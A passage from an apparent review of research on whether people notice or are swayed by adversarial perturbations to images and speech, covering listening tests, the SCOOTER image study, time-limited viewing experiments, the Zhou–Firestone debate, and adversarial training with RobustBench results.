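| Kreuk and colleagues | 50 | 8 | 54% | 1.6 |
| Schwarzer and colleagues | 12 | 15 | 59% | 2.4 |

Schwarzer and colleagues allowed for dependence between answers by using a two-way bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws both the listeners and the clips at random and recalculates the average. The lower 95% bound was 47.8%, so their result is compatible with guessing, although they acknowledge that a less cautious test might find it significant. This correction would probably weaken the result of Cisse and colleagues less, because it matters less with 100 clips than with 12. All three scores are slightly above 50%, which fits a faint audible difference somewhat better than no difference.

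Perturbations that also have to survive room acoustics are much easier to hear. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) tested recordings designed to be both robust and imperceptible. People heard noise in 83% of them, compared with 6% of clean recordings. When people heard the clean and altered versions and had to pick the original, they were right 89% of the time. In another test, they judged the two versions to be different 71% of the time. All three figures were higher (100%, 97% and 95%) for robust recordings made without masking, so masking made the changes harder to hear, but people still usually noticed them.

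### Whether people still understand the speech

People can notice that a recording sounds abnormal without hearing the phrase that a speech recogniser transcribes from it. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) reports a test of six altered recordings, each with a phrase planted for a speech recogniser. Between 32% and 56% of listeners heard something abnormal, but none heard the phrase. When they saw a list of possible phrases, at most 8% picked the right one, and about two-thirds or more said they were not sure. The paper also cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues with altered songs, in which about 65% of listeners noticed abnormal noise but only 2.2% realised that the lyrics had changed.

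For ordinary speech, whether people still understand the original words matters more than whether they notice the change. In June 2026, Liao and colleagues published an attack that alters speech features instead of adding noise. Ten volunteers transcribed the altered recordings with a word error rate of 5.47%, compared with 75.43% for the speech recogniser Whisper-small under the same attack settings. In a 20-word sentence, that is about one error for the people and 15 for the recogniser. Liao and colleagues do not say whether both transcribed the same clips, but a difference in clips is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

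They also do not report how well the volunteers transcribed the original recordings. People mishear names and make typing errors even without an attack, so the attack may have raised the volunteers' word error rate by anywhere from zero to about five percentage points.

The same volunteers judged 86% of the pairs of original and altered clips to be indistinguishable. When they heard altered clips alone, they found no significant distortion in 92%. The test had no pairs of identical clips as a control, so it is unclear how many of the other 14% of pairs were real detections. In the test by Qin and colleagues, people reported noise even in some clean recordings.

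A noise-removal network allows a more direct comparison because its output is sound, so the same people can judge both its input and its output. Schwarzer and colleagues had their 15 listeners transcribe 18 five-second clips. Six were perturbed recordings, six were the network's output from perturbed recordings, and six were its output from unperturbed ones. Listeners could understand the perturbed speech reasonably well before the network processed it, but almost none of it afterwards. The share of words they got right differed by at least 46 percentage points, at 95% confidence. This test also lacked recordings that were neither perturbed nor processed, so it cannot show whether the perturbation made the speech slightly harder to understand.

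Transcription is a demanding test, so people who fail it may still have heard something. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) revisited hidden voice commands, which are garbled sounds that speech recognisers can decode but people supposedly cannot understand. Earlier transcription tests had suggested that nobody heard the messages. In this experiment, people heard each command forwards and backwards and had to say which version contained English speech. They were right 70.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

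This makes the low human WER in the June 2026 study more convincing, since nobody can guess a whole sentence by chance. It is also a reason for some caution about planted phrases that "none" of the listeners heard, because those listeners could answer "not sure". A forced choice might have shown that some had picked up part of the phrase.

### SCOOTER: testing altered photographs on people

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, developed a procedure for testing whether people notice alterations to a photograph. They applied it to "unrestricted" attacks, which have no limit on how much they can change the pixels. Some recolour parts of the picture, and others redraw it with diffusion models, a type of image generator. Earlier papers had described such attacks as imperceptible.

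Participants first had to pass a colour-vision test and show they understood the task by picking out the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs, plus six attention-check images, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The software drew the pictures at random, so participants usually had no original to compare with. This is closer to everyday viewing than an ABX test, in which the original is always available.

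SCOOTER uses an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the difference between real and altered pictures is too large. Researchers have to show that the average ratings of the two differ by no more than 0.2 points in either direction, and a study with too few participants will usually fail to show this. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that there is no difference, so researchers can easily fail to find one in a small or careless study and then claim that the attack is imperceptible.

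The same approach would have suited the ABX test in the Houdini paper. Assuming its 900 answers were independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of correct answers is about 56.5%. The perturbations would have passed if the researchers had set a limit of 57% beforehand, but not if they had set it at 55%.

Fazlija and colleagues collected full sets of ratings from 346 participants. The gap in the table is the average rating of real pictures minus that of altered ones.

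| Attack | Type | Success against the model | Real pictures | Altered pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Recolouring | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolouring | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Recolouring | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

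None of the six attacks passed, and even the smallest gap was more than five times the permitted difference. A seventh, designed to transfer between models, also failed, with a gap of 1.01. Ratings of real pictures were never close to +2, and they were lowest in the groups that saw images from the seventh attack (0.49), AdvPP and ACA. When the altered pictures were more convincing, people became less sure about the real ones, so a study needs its own real pictures for comparison.

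The test conditions made the attacks easier to notice. The target network had gone through adversarial training, so the attacks probably had to make larger changes than they would against an ordinary network. Participants also knew to look for alterations, and about half the pictures had them. People scrolling past a photograph would presumably notice less. Because these attacks have no pixel budget, their failure is weak evidence about whether people would notice perturbations of one or two brightness steps, like those in the Houdini road scenes.

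The ratings also do not measure whether people still recognized what a picture showed. Fazlija and colleagues count an attack as successful only if people give the altered picture the same label as the original, but they asked participants just to rate whether a picture looked modified. This omission matters most for ACA, which often produced a new picture that only vaguely resembled the original.

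Attacks with a pixel budget can also be visible. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) points out that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably against a robust network.

### Why formulas cannot replace viewers and listeners

For its road scenes and body poses, the Houdini paper relies on two formulas, the root-mean-square pixel change and the structural similarity index (SSIM). Neither the root-mean-square change nor the perturbation budget ε depends on how the changes are arranged. If every pixel in a plain grey picture becomes eight steps lighter or darker, both measures equal eight steps, whatever the pattern. At a normal viewing distance, the eye largely blurs a fine chequerboard of these lighter and darker pixels back to grey, but if the left half becomes lighter and the right half darker, there is an obvious edge down the middle.

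SSIM does better because it compares small patches. For two patches with average brightness m₁ and m₂, variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance c, it is

[(2m₁m₂ + k₁) / (m₁² + m₂² + k₁)] × [(2c + k₂) / (v₁ + v₂ + k₂)],

where k₁ and k₂ are small constants that keep the result stable. Add random noise with a standard deviation of four brightness steps to a patch of smooth sky whose own standard deviation is two steps. With the usual constants, SSIM falls to about 0.81. The same noise on foliage with a standard deviation of 40 steps leaves it at about 0.995. This matches the common experience that noise is easier to see on a smooth surface.

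The published structural similarity (SSIM) score is normally an average over the whole picture. If a conspicuous blotch covers 1% of the picture and has an SSIM of 0.2, while the rest is unchanged, the average is still 0.992. The average SSIM of about 0.994 for the targeted attacks on road scenes therefore doesn't rule out a visible flaw.

Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 such image measures with their participants' ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For SemAdv, which changes hue and saturation, SSIM had the lowest correlation, 0.07, possibly because it usually works on brightness and ignores colour. The best measure overall, TOPIQ, reached 0.46 for SemAdv but at most 0.27 for the other attacks. Some of the low correlations reflect noisy ratings, since each NCF picture had fewer than two ratings on average.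 But the AdvPP pictures had about ten each, and no measure exceeded 0.10 for them.

People and the automatic measures disagreed most about NCF, whose recolouring people found the easiest to spot. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight automatic measures of quality and realism into one ranking, NCF came first by a wide margin. AdvPP, which people found the most convincing, came second to last. One of those measures, the Fréchet distance, compares a whole set of altered pictures with a set of real ones and tends to give worse values to small sets. NCF succeeded on about 2,700 pictures and AdvPP on about 240, so set size may account for part of the result. TOPIQ avoids this problem by scoring each picture separately, but its averages for the two attacks were still almost the same, 0.35 and 0.36, while people's ratings differed by more than a point.

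For sound, the usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the recording with the power of the change. Like any measure based on sample-by-sample differences, it can be very misleading when the timing shifts. Schwarzer and colleagues note that a delay of a few milliseconds can produce a very large mean squared error while barely affecting intelligibility. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) used the signal-to-noise ratio and PESQ, a formula that simulates human hearing, but said that nobody knew how closely either matched what people hear.

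Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, tested this with 200 listeners and 18,000 pairs of ten-second music clips. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated with people's similarity ratings at only 0.18. The correlation was 0.26 when people instead chose which of two altered clips sounded closer to the original. The best existing measure tested reached 0.44. But the alterations only imitated attacks, and they included changes of pitch and speed as well as added noise. Mixing such different changes makes the signal-to-noise ratio look worse than it might for faint noise alone.

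Formulas remain useful for screening thousands of recordings before a smaller test with people. *Dompteur* (2021), a defence meant to force attackers to use audible perturbations, used a version of the signal-to-noise ratio in this way. Its developers then played speech, music and birdsong to listeners, who rated several versions of each recording, including a hidden copy of the original and a deliberately poor one. The ratings confirmed that the perturbations had become audible.

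## Whether the same perturbations sway human judgement

Nearly everyone who is asked what an altered photograph shows answers correctly, so this question will not reveal a slight leaning towards the model's wrong answer. To detect one, experimenters have to make the task so hard that a small influence changes some answers, or ask a question that the picture's real content doesn't settle. They also need a control, because any noise can make a picture harder to recognise.

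### Brief glimpses and upside-down perturbations

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues made the task hard by limiting viewing time. They showed 38 people each photograph for about a fifteenth of a second, then immediately showed ten high-contrast random patterns to stop the visual system from processing it further. Participants then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session.

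The researchers computed each perturbation on ten image classifiers together, because a change that fools many models is more likely to fool another one. Each classifier had an extra first layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. For the main comparison, the researchers kept only pictures that fooled all ten. They limited the perturbation to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, which was large enough for people to see but too small to change what an unhurried viewer would call the object.

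As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped pattern has the same size under either norm and the same texture, but its light and dark patches no longer line up with the edges of the object. The researchers tested both versions on two classifiers that they had not used to compute the perturbations. The classifiers labelled only 6% to 17% of the pictures correctly with the perturbation the right way up, and 85% to 95% with it upside down. If people made more errors only because of the noise, they should do equally badly on both versions.

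People made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues, who republished the experiment in 2023 as the first of a series, put the difference in error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points (a 95% confidence interval). Elsayed and colleagues report that 22 of 35 people did worse on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on vegetables. Their printed example, a spider that looked like a snake, is much weaker evidence because so few people viewed it. One of four viewers called the original a snake, and four of six called the altered version a snake.

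More errors alone do not show that people moved towards the model's answer. With only two buttons, someone who cannot tell what an altered cat is will press "dog" about half the time. The researchers therefore added trials in which both answers were wrong. In a session on cats and dogs, they might show an airplane perturbed towards "dog", with a slightly larger budget of 40 steps. They perturbed equal numbers of pictures towards each class, so someone who said "dog" whenever a picture looked odd would match the target only half the time. In all three groups, people chose the target significantly more than half the time. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes, where people also answered fastest.

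The errors may also occur because an adversarial pattern covers the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped pattern covers something less important. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with about 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% for adversarial pictures and 8.9% for controls. The 4.6-point difference is within the range they found for brief viewing, and they accept that covering up details may explain some of the original effect. This does not explain the airplane trials well, since hiding part of an airplane gives people no obvious reason to prefer "dog" to "cat".

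### Unhurried choices between two versions

For their next experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller changes and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions might show an omelette, so the picture's content favoured neither answer. Each pixel could change by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps, depending on the condition.

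The researchers paired the pictures in three ways. The table uses "cat" as the example, but they also tested other classes. The last column shows how far choices moved from 50% towards the model's answer, averaged over the four budgets.

| What both versions show | How they differ | Question | People | Shift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | One perturbed to look more like a cat to models, one less | More like a cat? | 389 | 3–5 points |
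| Something else | One perturbed towards "cat", one with the same pattern flipped left to right | More like a cat? | 396 | 5–7 points |
| Something else | One perturbed towards "cat", one towards "truck" | More like a cat? In other blocks: more like a truck? | 389 | 5–7 points |

Sharpness could explain the result for real cats, since a perturbation that sharpens the picture may make the cat easier to recognise. The left-right flip preserves the amount and texture of the change, but viewers in a separate test found the unflipped versions more distorted. Participants in the main experiment might therefore have chosen the more distorted picture, although the researchers report that distortion did not explain the choices.

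The two-question design deals with both problems. Someone who always picks the sharper picture, or the more distorted one, will pick the same picture whether the question is about cats or trucks. That choice agrees with the models on one question and disagrees on the other, which averages out at 50%. Only someone who responds to the question itself can score higher. However, a question like "which omelette looks more like a cat?" sounds absurd, and people may have understood it in different ways.

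At a budget of two brightness steps, the effect was small but statistically significant in all three designs. With two questions, people chose the model's answer on 52% of trials. A neural network not used to compute the perturbations did so on 85.3%. If the perturbations determined some choices and the rest were 50/50 guesses, they determined about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's. Inattentive participants would pull the human figure towards 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

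Detecting an effect of two percentage points takes a lot of data. Each participant completed 96 trials besides the attention checks, so 389 people gave more than 37,000 answers. If a quarter of these were at the smallest budget, the standard error was about half a point. The Houdini listening test collected roughly 900 judgements, probably too few to detect an effect this small.

The shift in people's judgements grew as larger perturbations were allowed, and it was reliable for every class or pair of classes tested. It did not seem to come from a few unusual pictures. Pictures that influenced the unseen network more also tended to influence people more, but the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.29, so a network's response is a poor guide to which pictures will sway people.

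These findings warrant some caution, partly because the participants knew that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's. This may have encouraged them to look for faint patterns they would normally ignore. Also, all seven people who wrote the 2018 paper worked on the 2023 one, so the later results are not an independent replication. Both papers include the same brief-viewing experiment with 38 people, so it should count only once.

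### A bias is not a misperception

Someone who picks one of two omelette pictures as more like a cat doesn't mistake it for a cat. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. An ordinary image classifier cannot express this difference, because it has to give every picture a label from its list.

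A simple model shows how a perturbation can bias a comparison without causing mistakes. Suppose a number represents how much more a picture looks like a dog than a cat to a viewer, and it varies randomly from one look to the next with a standard deviation of one. For a clear photograph of a dog, the average is 4. The viewer says "cat" only when the number falls below zero, which happens about three times in 100,000.

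Now let a perturbation towards "cat" lower the average by 0.07. The viewer makes about four mistakes in 100,000 instead of three, which no realistic experiment could detect. But if the viewer compares the altered photograph with the original and picks the one more like a cat, only the difference between them matters. Both impressions vary, so their difference has a standard deviation of √2, and the viewer picks the altered version with probability

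Φ(0.07 / √2) ≈ 0.52,

where Φ(z) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below z. A result of 52% in a paired comparison is thus compatible with almost no misperception. A brief glimpse makes the same shift easier to detect than ordinary viewing does. If the average for a hurried look is 1 instead of 4, the error rate rises from 15.9% to 17.6%.

When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single altered pictures and asked what they were, people made relatively few errors, even with perturbations of 16 brightness steps. The influence on unhurried viewers therefore appears mainly when they have to choose between two versions of a picture, which people rarely do outside a laboratory. The researchers worry that a weak bias might still matter across a large population, for example if someone altered a politician's photograph to make the politician look more trustworthy. However, they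 tested only judgements about kinds of objects and animals, so it is unknown whether a perturbation can change how trustworthy someone looks.

Showing that unhurried viewers have misperceived an altered picture is also difficult in principle. Elsayed and colleagues assume that the correct label for an altered picture is the one people give to the original. If everyone who studies an altered picture of a cat at leisure calls it a dog, the perturbation may have fooled them, or it may have turned the picture into one of a dog. Distinguishing the two cases would require a standard other than human labels.

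*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that images from common attacks do fool people, in contrast to the 2018 result for unhurried viewers. It concludes that the original labels no longer fit those images. If so, a model that relabels such an image may not be making a mistake. The two results need not conflict, because a strong enough change to an image will alter what anyone sees.

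People should be easier to influence when a picture has no clear subject. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used pictures that lie near the border between two of a network's classes and tried to steer the choices of individual participants. Participants took longer over the pictures they disagreed about. A small perturbation to an ambiguous picture can change the label people give it, but this is weak evidence that the same would happen with a clear photograph of a dog.

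### Models that rely more on shape

Veerabadran and colleagues also tested whether perturbations from convolutional or self-attention networks influence people more. Convolutional networks build up their analysis from small neighbouring areas, while self-attention networks divide a picture into patches and can relate any patch to any other. Self-attention networks tend to rely more on an object's shape and less on its texture, as people do. In a test of this using pictures with unnatural textures, the self-attention model scored 46.9% for reliance on shape and the convolutional model 41.7%.

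In this experiment, 396 people saw two versions of a photograph, both perturbed towards the same wrong class, and chose the one that looked more like that class. They preferred the version made with a self-attention model by 10 to 13 percentage points. Its perturbations contained more edges, often along the outlines of objects in the original photograph. People also tended to prefer the version with stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16.

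Reliance on shape is a plausible explanation, but this test had no second question to help rule out others. Both versions aimed at the same class, so people would have shown the same preference if they had simply chosen the picture with more visible structure. The researchers found no difference in brightness or contrast between the two sets of pictures, but the edges may still have been more noticeable in one set.

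They also ran the two-question design separately with each kind of model. People chose the model's answer on 51.5% of trials for the convolutional networks and 52.5% for the self-attention networks, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.062). Both kinds of perturbation influenced people, so the effect doesn't depend on one network design. The evidence that shape-reliant models influence people more is less certain.

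### Can people guess the machine's label?

Zhou and Firestone tested whether people could work out how a machine had labelled images, most of which were fooling images or conspicuously altered pictures. In most of the eight experiments, participants heard about a machine that sometimes gives surprising answers and tried to guess its label for each picture. In one, they instead said what they thought each picture was.

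Most participants beat chance in every experiment. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the machine on average. The table shows both measures, and its last column corrects the average for guessing by treating each answer as either a definite match or a random guess.

| Pictures and task | Options | People above chance | Mean agreement | Guessing | Corrected for guessing |
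|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned fooling images: machine's label or a random one | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| The same: machine's first or second choice | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| The same: guess the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| The same: "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Fooling images like television static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
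| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% | 6% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in the corner | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% | 47% |
| 3D objects with an altered texture | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% | 19% |

In the task with 48 labels, about 90% of participants counted as agreeing with the machine above chance, even though average agreement was only about 10%. Each participant labelled 48 pictures, so guessing would produce one match on average. Anyone with two or more matches counted as above chance, as did half of those with exactly one. Suppose everyone recognised four pictures and guessed the other 44. They would match the machine on about 4.9 of 48 pictures, or 10.2%, almost exactly the measured average, and all of them would count as above chance. In the actual data, none of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the machine on even half the pictures.

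The share of people above chance also has a high baseline. Dujmović and colleagues worked out what would happen if the participants were blindfolded. About 37% would get exactly one match by luck and about 26% would get two or more, so the method would count

26% + 37%/2 ≈ 45%

of them as agreeing with the machine. The reported 88% and 90% are still far above that.

Both measures are correct. The share of people who scored above chance shows whether the ability is widespread or limited to a few unusually perceptive people. Zhou and Firestone preferred this measure because attention and motivation affect raw accuracy. Mean agreement shows how often people and the machine give the same answer, which matters more for the claim that they see the pictures alike. Here, most people agreed with the machine more often than expected by chance, but the agreement was weak.

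The choice of labels matters at least as much as the measure. When one picture, a glowing orange curve, came with the labels "volcano" and "bagel", people could choose "volcano" just because volcanoes glow. Dujmović and colleagues therefore took ten of the patterned images and gave each three rival labels that shared some visible feature with it. For the orange curve, the options were "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Another 100 people, who saw the same pictures with randomly drawn rivals, agreed with it 49.8% of the time. The network had chosen from all 1,000 of its labels with over 99% confidence.

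These results suggest that people use features such as colour and curvature to rule out bad labels, without recognising the particular object. But the researchers chose the rival labels by eye to fit the pictures. If those labels fitted better than the network's, agreement was bound to be low. Zhou and Firestone had tried a less subjective test, using the network's second choice as the rival, and people still preferred its first choice 61.6% of the time. Dujmović and colleagues object that when a network is this confident in its first choice, its second may not be a serious alternative for people. Random rivals probably overstate the agreement, and handpicked ones may understate it.

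Agreement also varied widely between pictures. People, like the network, saw a chain-link fence in one image, but across all 48 images the network's label ranked only ninth or tenth on average among people's choices. Dujmović and colleagues also tested other fooling images from the same collection, for the same classes. Agreement was well above chance for the images that looked most like their class and below chance for those that looked least like it, although the network labelled both sets with equal confidence.

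When Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers generated their own static-like images, people's agreement with the network was at chance overall and not significantly better for any single image. Agreement had been above chance for all eight static images in Zhou and Firestone's earlier study, but Zhou and Firestone mention that a small object was often visible near the centre on close inspection. In *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (2019), an early version of their reply, Dujmović and colleagues also asked people to rate their confidence in their choices. The ratings were far below the network's 99.6% confidence, which suggests that many answers were guesses.

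Some fooling images fail to transfer even between networks, so Dujmović and colleagues also tested people on 20 images that ten networks classified confidently and mostly in the same way. People chose the networks' label much more often than chance when the alternative labels were random, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were handpicked. Any two networks, by contrast, agreed on more than 90% of the images. People agreed with one another more than with the networks. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with generated images and adversarially trained models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

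This result leaves one of Zhou and Firestone's predictions unsettled. They had suggested that if noise is visible, works on many models and fools a system as accurate as people, people will tend to see the resulting images as the class the system names. Results for the 20 images support this when the alternative labels were random, but count against it when they were handpicked. For faint noise, as in the picture of a panda that a network called a gibbon, Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see the gibbon even if forced to choose. Later results with noise of two brightness steps suggest that faint noise can influence people, but that its effect is much smaller than those in this dispute.

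### Understanding garbled commands

For speech, the closest experiments use "hidden voice commands", which sound garbled because their makers remove features of speech that the recogniser doesn't need. *Can you hear me now?* (2020), by Michael Lepori and Chaz Firestone of Johns Hopkins University, reports five preregistered experiments with 100 people each. In the first, the comparison of forwards and backwards clips already described, people were right 70.6% of the time, and in a repeat of it they were right 63.8% of the time. When people heard one clip at a time and had to say whether it contained speech, they were right 62.2% of the time.

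People can tell speech from non-speech without understanding the words. The next two experiments therefore used familiar phrases without their last word, such as "It is no use crying over spilled", and asked people to choose between "milk" and the ending of another phrase. They chose correctly 67.6% of the time. Lepori and Firestone then hid the two options until the clip had finished, to check that seeing them had not helped people make out the words. Among people who played the clip only once, accuracy was 69.8%. These experiments used the 20 phrases that people had most easily recognised as speech, so accuracy would probably be lower for randomly selected phrases.

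In the last experiment, the clips contained sums such as "six minus two", and people chose between two answers. They were right 64.6% of the time. Someone who heard only "minus" could beat chance by choosing the smaller number. But people were right 67.8% of the time on the trials where this kind of guess would give the wrong answer, so they must have understood more than the operation. If they either understood a sum fully or guessed, they understood about 29% of the sums.

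None of this shows that adversarial perturbations sway people's hearing. A garbled command begins as ordinary synthetic speech and still contains the message, so people who make it out are hearing correctly. A faint perturbation makes the recogniser return a different sentence from the one in the recording. If it also made people lean towards the recogniser's sentence, they would be showing a bias like the one found for photographs.

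The paired-picture design could be adapted to test this. Listeners would hear two versions of "turn left", one perturbed towards "turn right" and the other towards "turn back". In some trials they would say which sounded more like "turn right", and in others which sounded more like "turn back". None of the listening tests described so far did this, and it is unclear whether anyone has. The closest is the test with planted phrases, but it had only six recordings and a "not sure" option, and was not designed to detect a shift of a few percentage points.

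## Whether models trained against attacks perceive as people do

Perturbations computed on ordinary models usually move people's choices by only a few percentage points. If ordinary models fail because they rely on faint patterns that people ignore, training them to resist perturbations might make them more like people by teaching them to ignore those patterns too. But a model could also resist small changes in a way unrelated to human sight or hearing, so resistance to attack and likeness to people need separate tests.

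### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training shows a model each picture as it is. Adversarial training first attacks the picture, then trains the model to give the altered version its correct label. Aleksander Madry and colleagues put this in its usual form in 2018. With w for the model's weights, training looks for

the minimum over w of the average over all (x, y) of [the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; w)].

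In the part in square brackets, the attacker looks for the change within the budget that raises the loss most. The defender chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the training pictures. Neither problem can be solved first, because changing the weights changes which perturbation is worst.

Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with a short run of PGD, the many-step gradient attack. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, 2023) trained artificial neural networks (ANNs) this way. With an L2 budget of 3, their attack took seven steps of length 0.5. They then updated the weights as usual, using the altered picture and the correct label. Each update therefore took about eight gradient computations instead of one, and training a network took about eight days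 on four high-end graphics processors.

The earlier toy model, with its 3,072 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, shows how adversarial training affects the weights. If a picture scores 0.5 for the correct answer, the worst perturbation within a budget of 8/255 lowers the score to −0.46. Ordinary training computes a loss of 0.47 from the original score, and adversarial training computes 0.95 from the lowered one. Suppose another model reaches the same score of 0.5 with only 300 inputs and weights of the same size. An attacker with the same budget can lower its score by only 0.09, so its worst-case loss is 0.51. The two models have the same ordinary loss on this picture, but the second has a much lower adversarial loss. Adversarial training therefore pushes models away from thousands of faint cues and towards fewer, stronger ones.

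### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The true figure can be lower than the measured one, because a better attack might succeed on pictures where the tested attack failed. It can't be higher, because every successful attack shows that the model is vulnerable on that picture.

In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an adversarially trained model on 50 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The model classified 46 correctly before any attack and 29 after a PGD attack. A stronger version of PGD left 27 correct, and adding another attack with a different loss left 26. The same model's measured robust accuracy fell from 58% to 52% as the attacks became stronger.

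RobustBench makes results comparable by testing models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks that usually gives lower robust accuracy than the original publications reported. A copy of the ranking from about 2020 lists four published defences with a robust accuracy below 1.5%, one of them at zero. The ranking excludes models that add randomness, hide their gradients or run an optimisation for each prediction, because these methods often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model, which can lower that model's robust accuracy further.

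The table shows accuracy on unaltered pictures and under AutoAttack. Both budgets use the L∞ norm.

| Pictures and budget | Model | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Top-ranked model, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
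| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from RobustBench, and the newest entries in its software's model tables date from 2024. Reznik and colleagues report the ImageNet figures, which are based on 1,000 photographs from a collection with 1,000 classes. With that sample size, each ImageNet figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the gap between the two best models may be due to chance.

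On CIFAR-10, the top-ranked model loses only about one point of ordinary accuracy in exchange for its robustness, whereas the 2018 model lost almost eight. It still fails on a quarter of the pictures under attack. Some of these failures may not be mistakes, because a strong attack can change a tiny picture so much that it no longer fits its original label. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which introduced the model, includes a small test of people on pictures altered to fool the model rather than people. It estimates that people would classify about 90% of these pictures correctly.

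Adversarial training can also make a model worse at recognizing pictures through fog, which people do easily. Croce and colleagues tested models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74% of them correctly, but three adversarially trained models classified only 22% to 39% correctly. Fog is an exception, since adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of distortion. Still, the result shows that a model can resist the worst change of eight brightness steps and do badly with a visible change that wasn't designed to fool it.

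### Large models and visible distortions

Models trained on very large collections of web pictures handle common visible distortions much better, perhaps partly because they saw blurred, noisy and foggy photographs in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions for *LAION-C* that are unlikely to occur even in such collections. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with geometric shapes.

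One study tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two vision-language models from 2024, which accept pictures and text. For comparison, 19 people sorted distorted pictures into 16 classes in a laboratory. The test was difficult for current models, including the two vision-language models, but the best models matched or beat the best people. In earlier tests of unfamiliar distortions, people had usually done better than models.

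This result does not show that vision-language models resist adversarial perturbations. A mosaic is the same for every model, but an attacker computes a perturbation to exploit a particular one. The ordinary CIFAR-10 model does well on clean pictures and fairly well on foggy ones, yet gets nothing right under attack. Only an attack on GPT-4o could show whether it would do better. Outsiders would have to use a black-box attack, and if that failed, the measured accuracy would again be only an upper bound.

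### Changing what people report

If adversarial training makes a model respond to the same features as people do, perturbations computed on that model should affect people too. Gaziv and colleagues tested this with four versions of ResNet-50, an image classifier: one trained normally and three trained adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They perturbed photographs from nine animal classes, such as dog, frog and crab, either to move the model away from the correct class or to make it output a particular wrong one.

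The 119 online participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, without the mask of random patterns that Elsayed and colleagues had used, and then chose one of the nine classes. Gaziv and colleagues corrected the results for careless answers, whose rate they estimated from extra trials with a plain circle or triangle.

Perturbations from the ordinary model had almost no effect. But with the largest perturbations from the model trained against attacks with a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When these perturbations targeted a particular class, people picked that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target class, within the same budget, had no such effect. The results were nearly the same whether people saw the picture for a tenth of a second or eight-tenths, so hurried viewing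 is unlikely to explain them.

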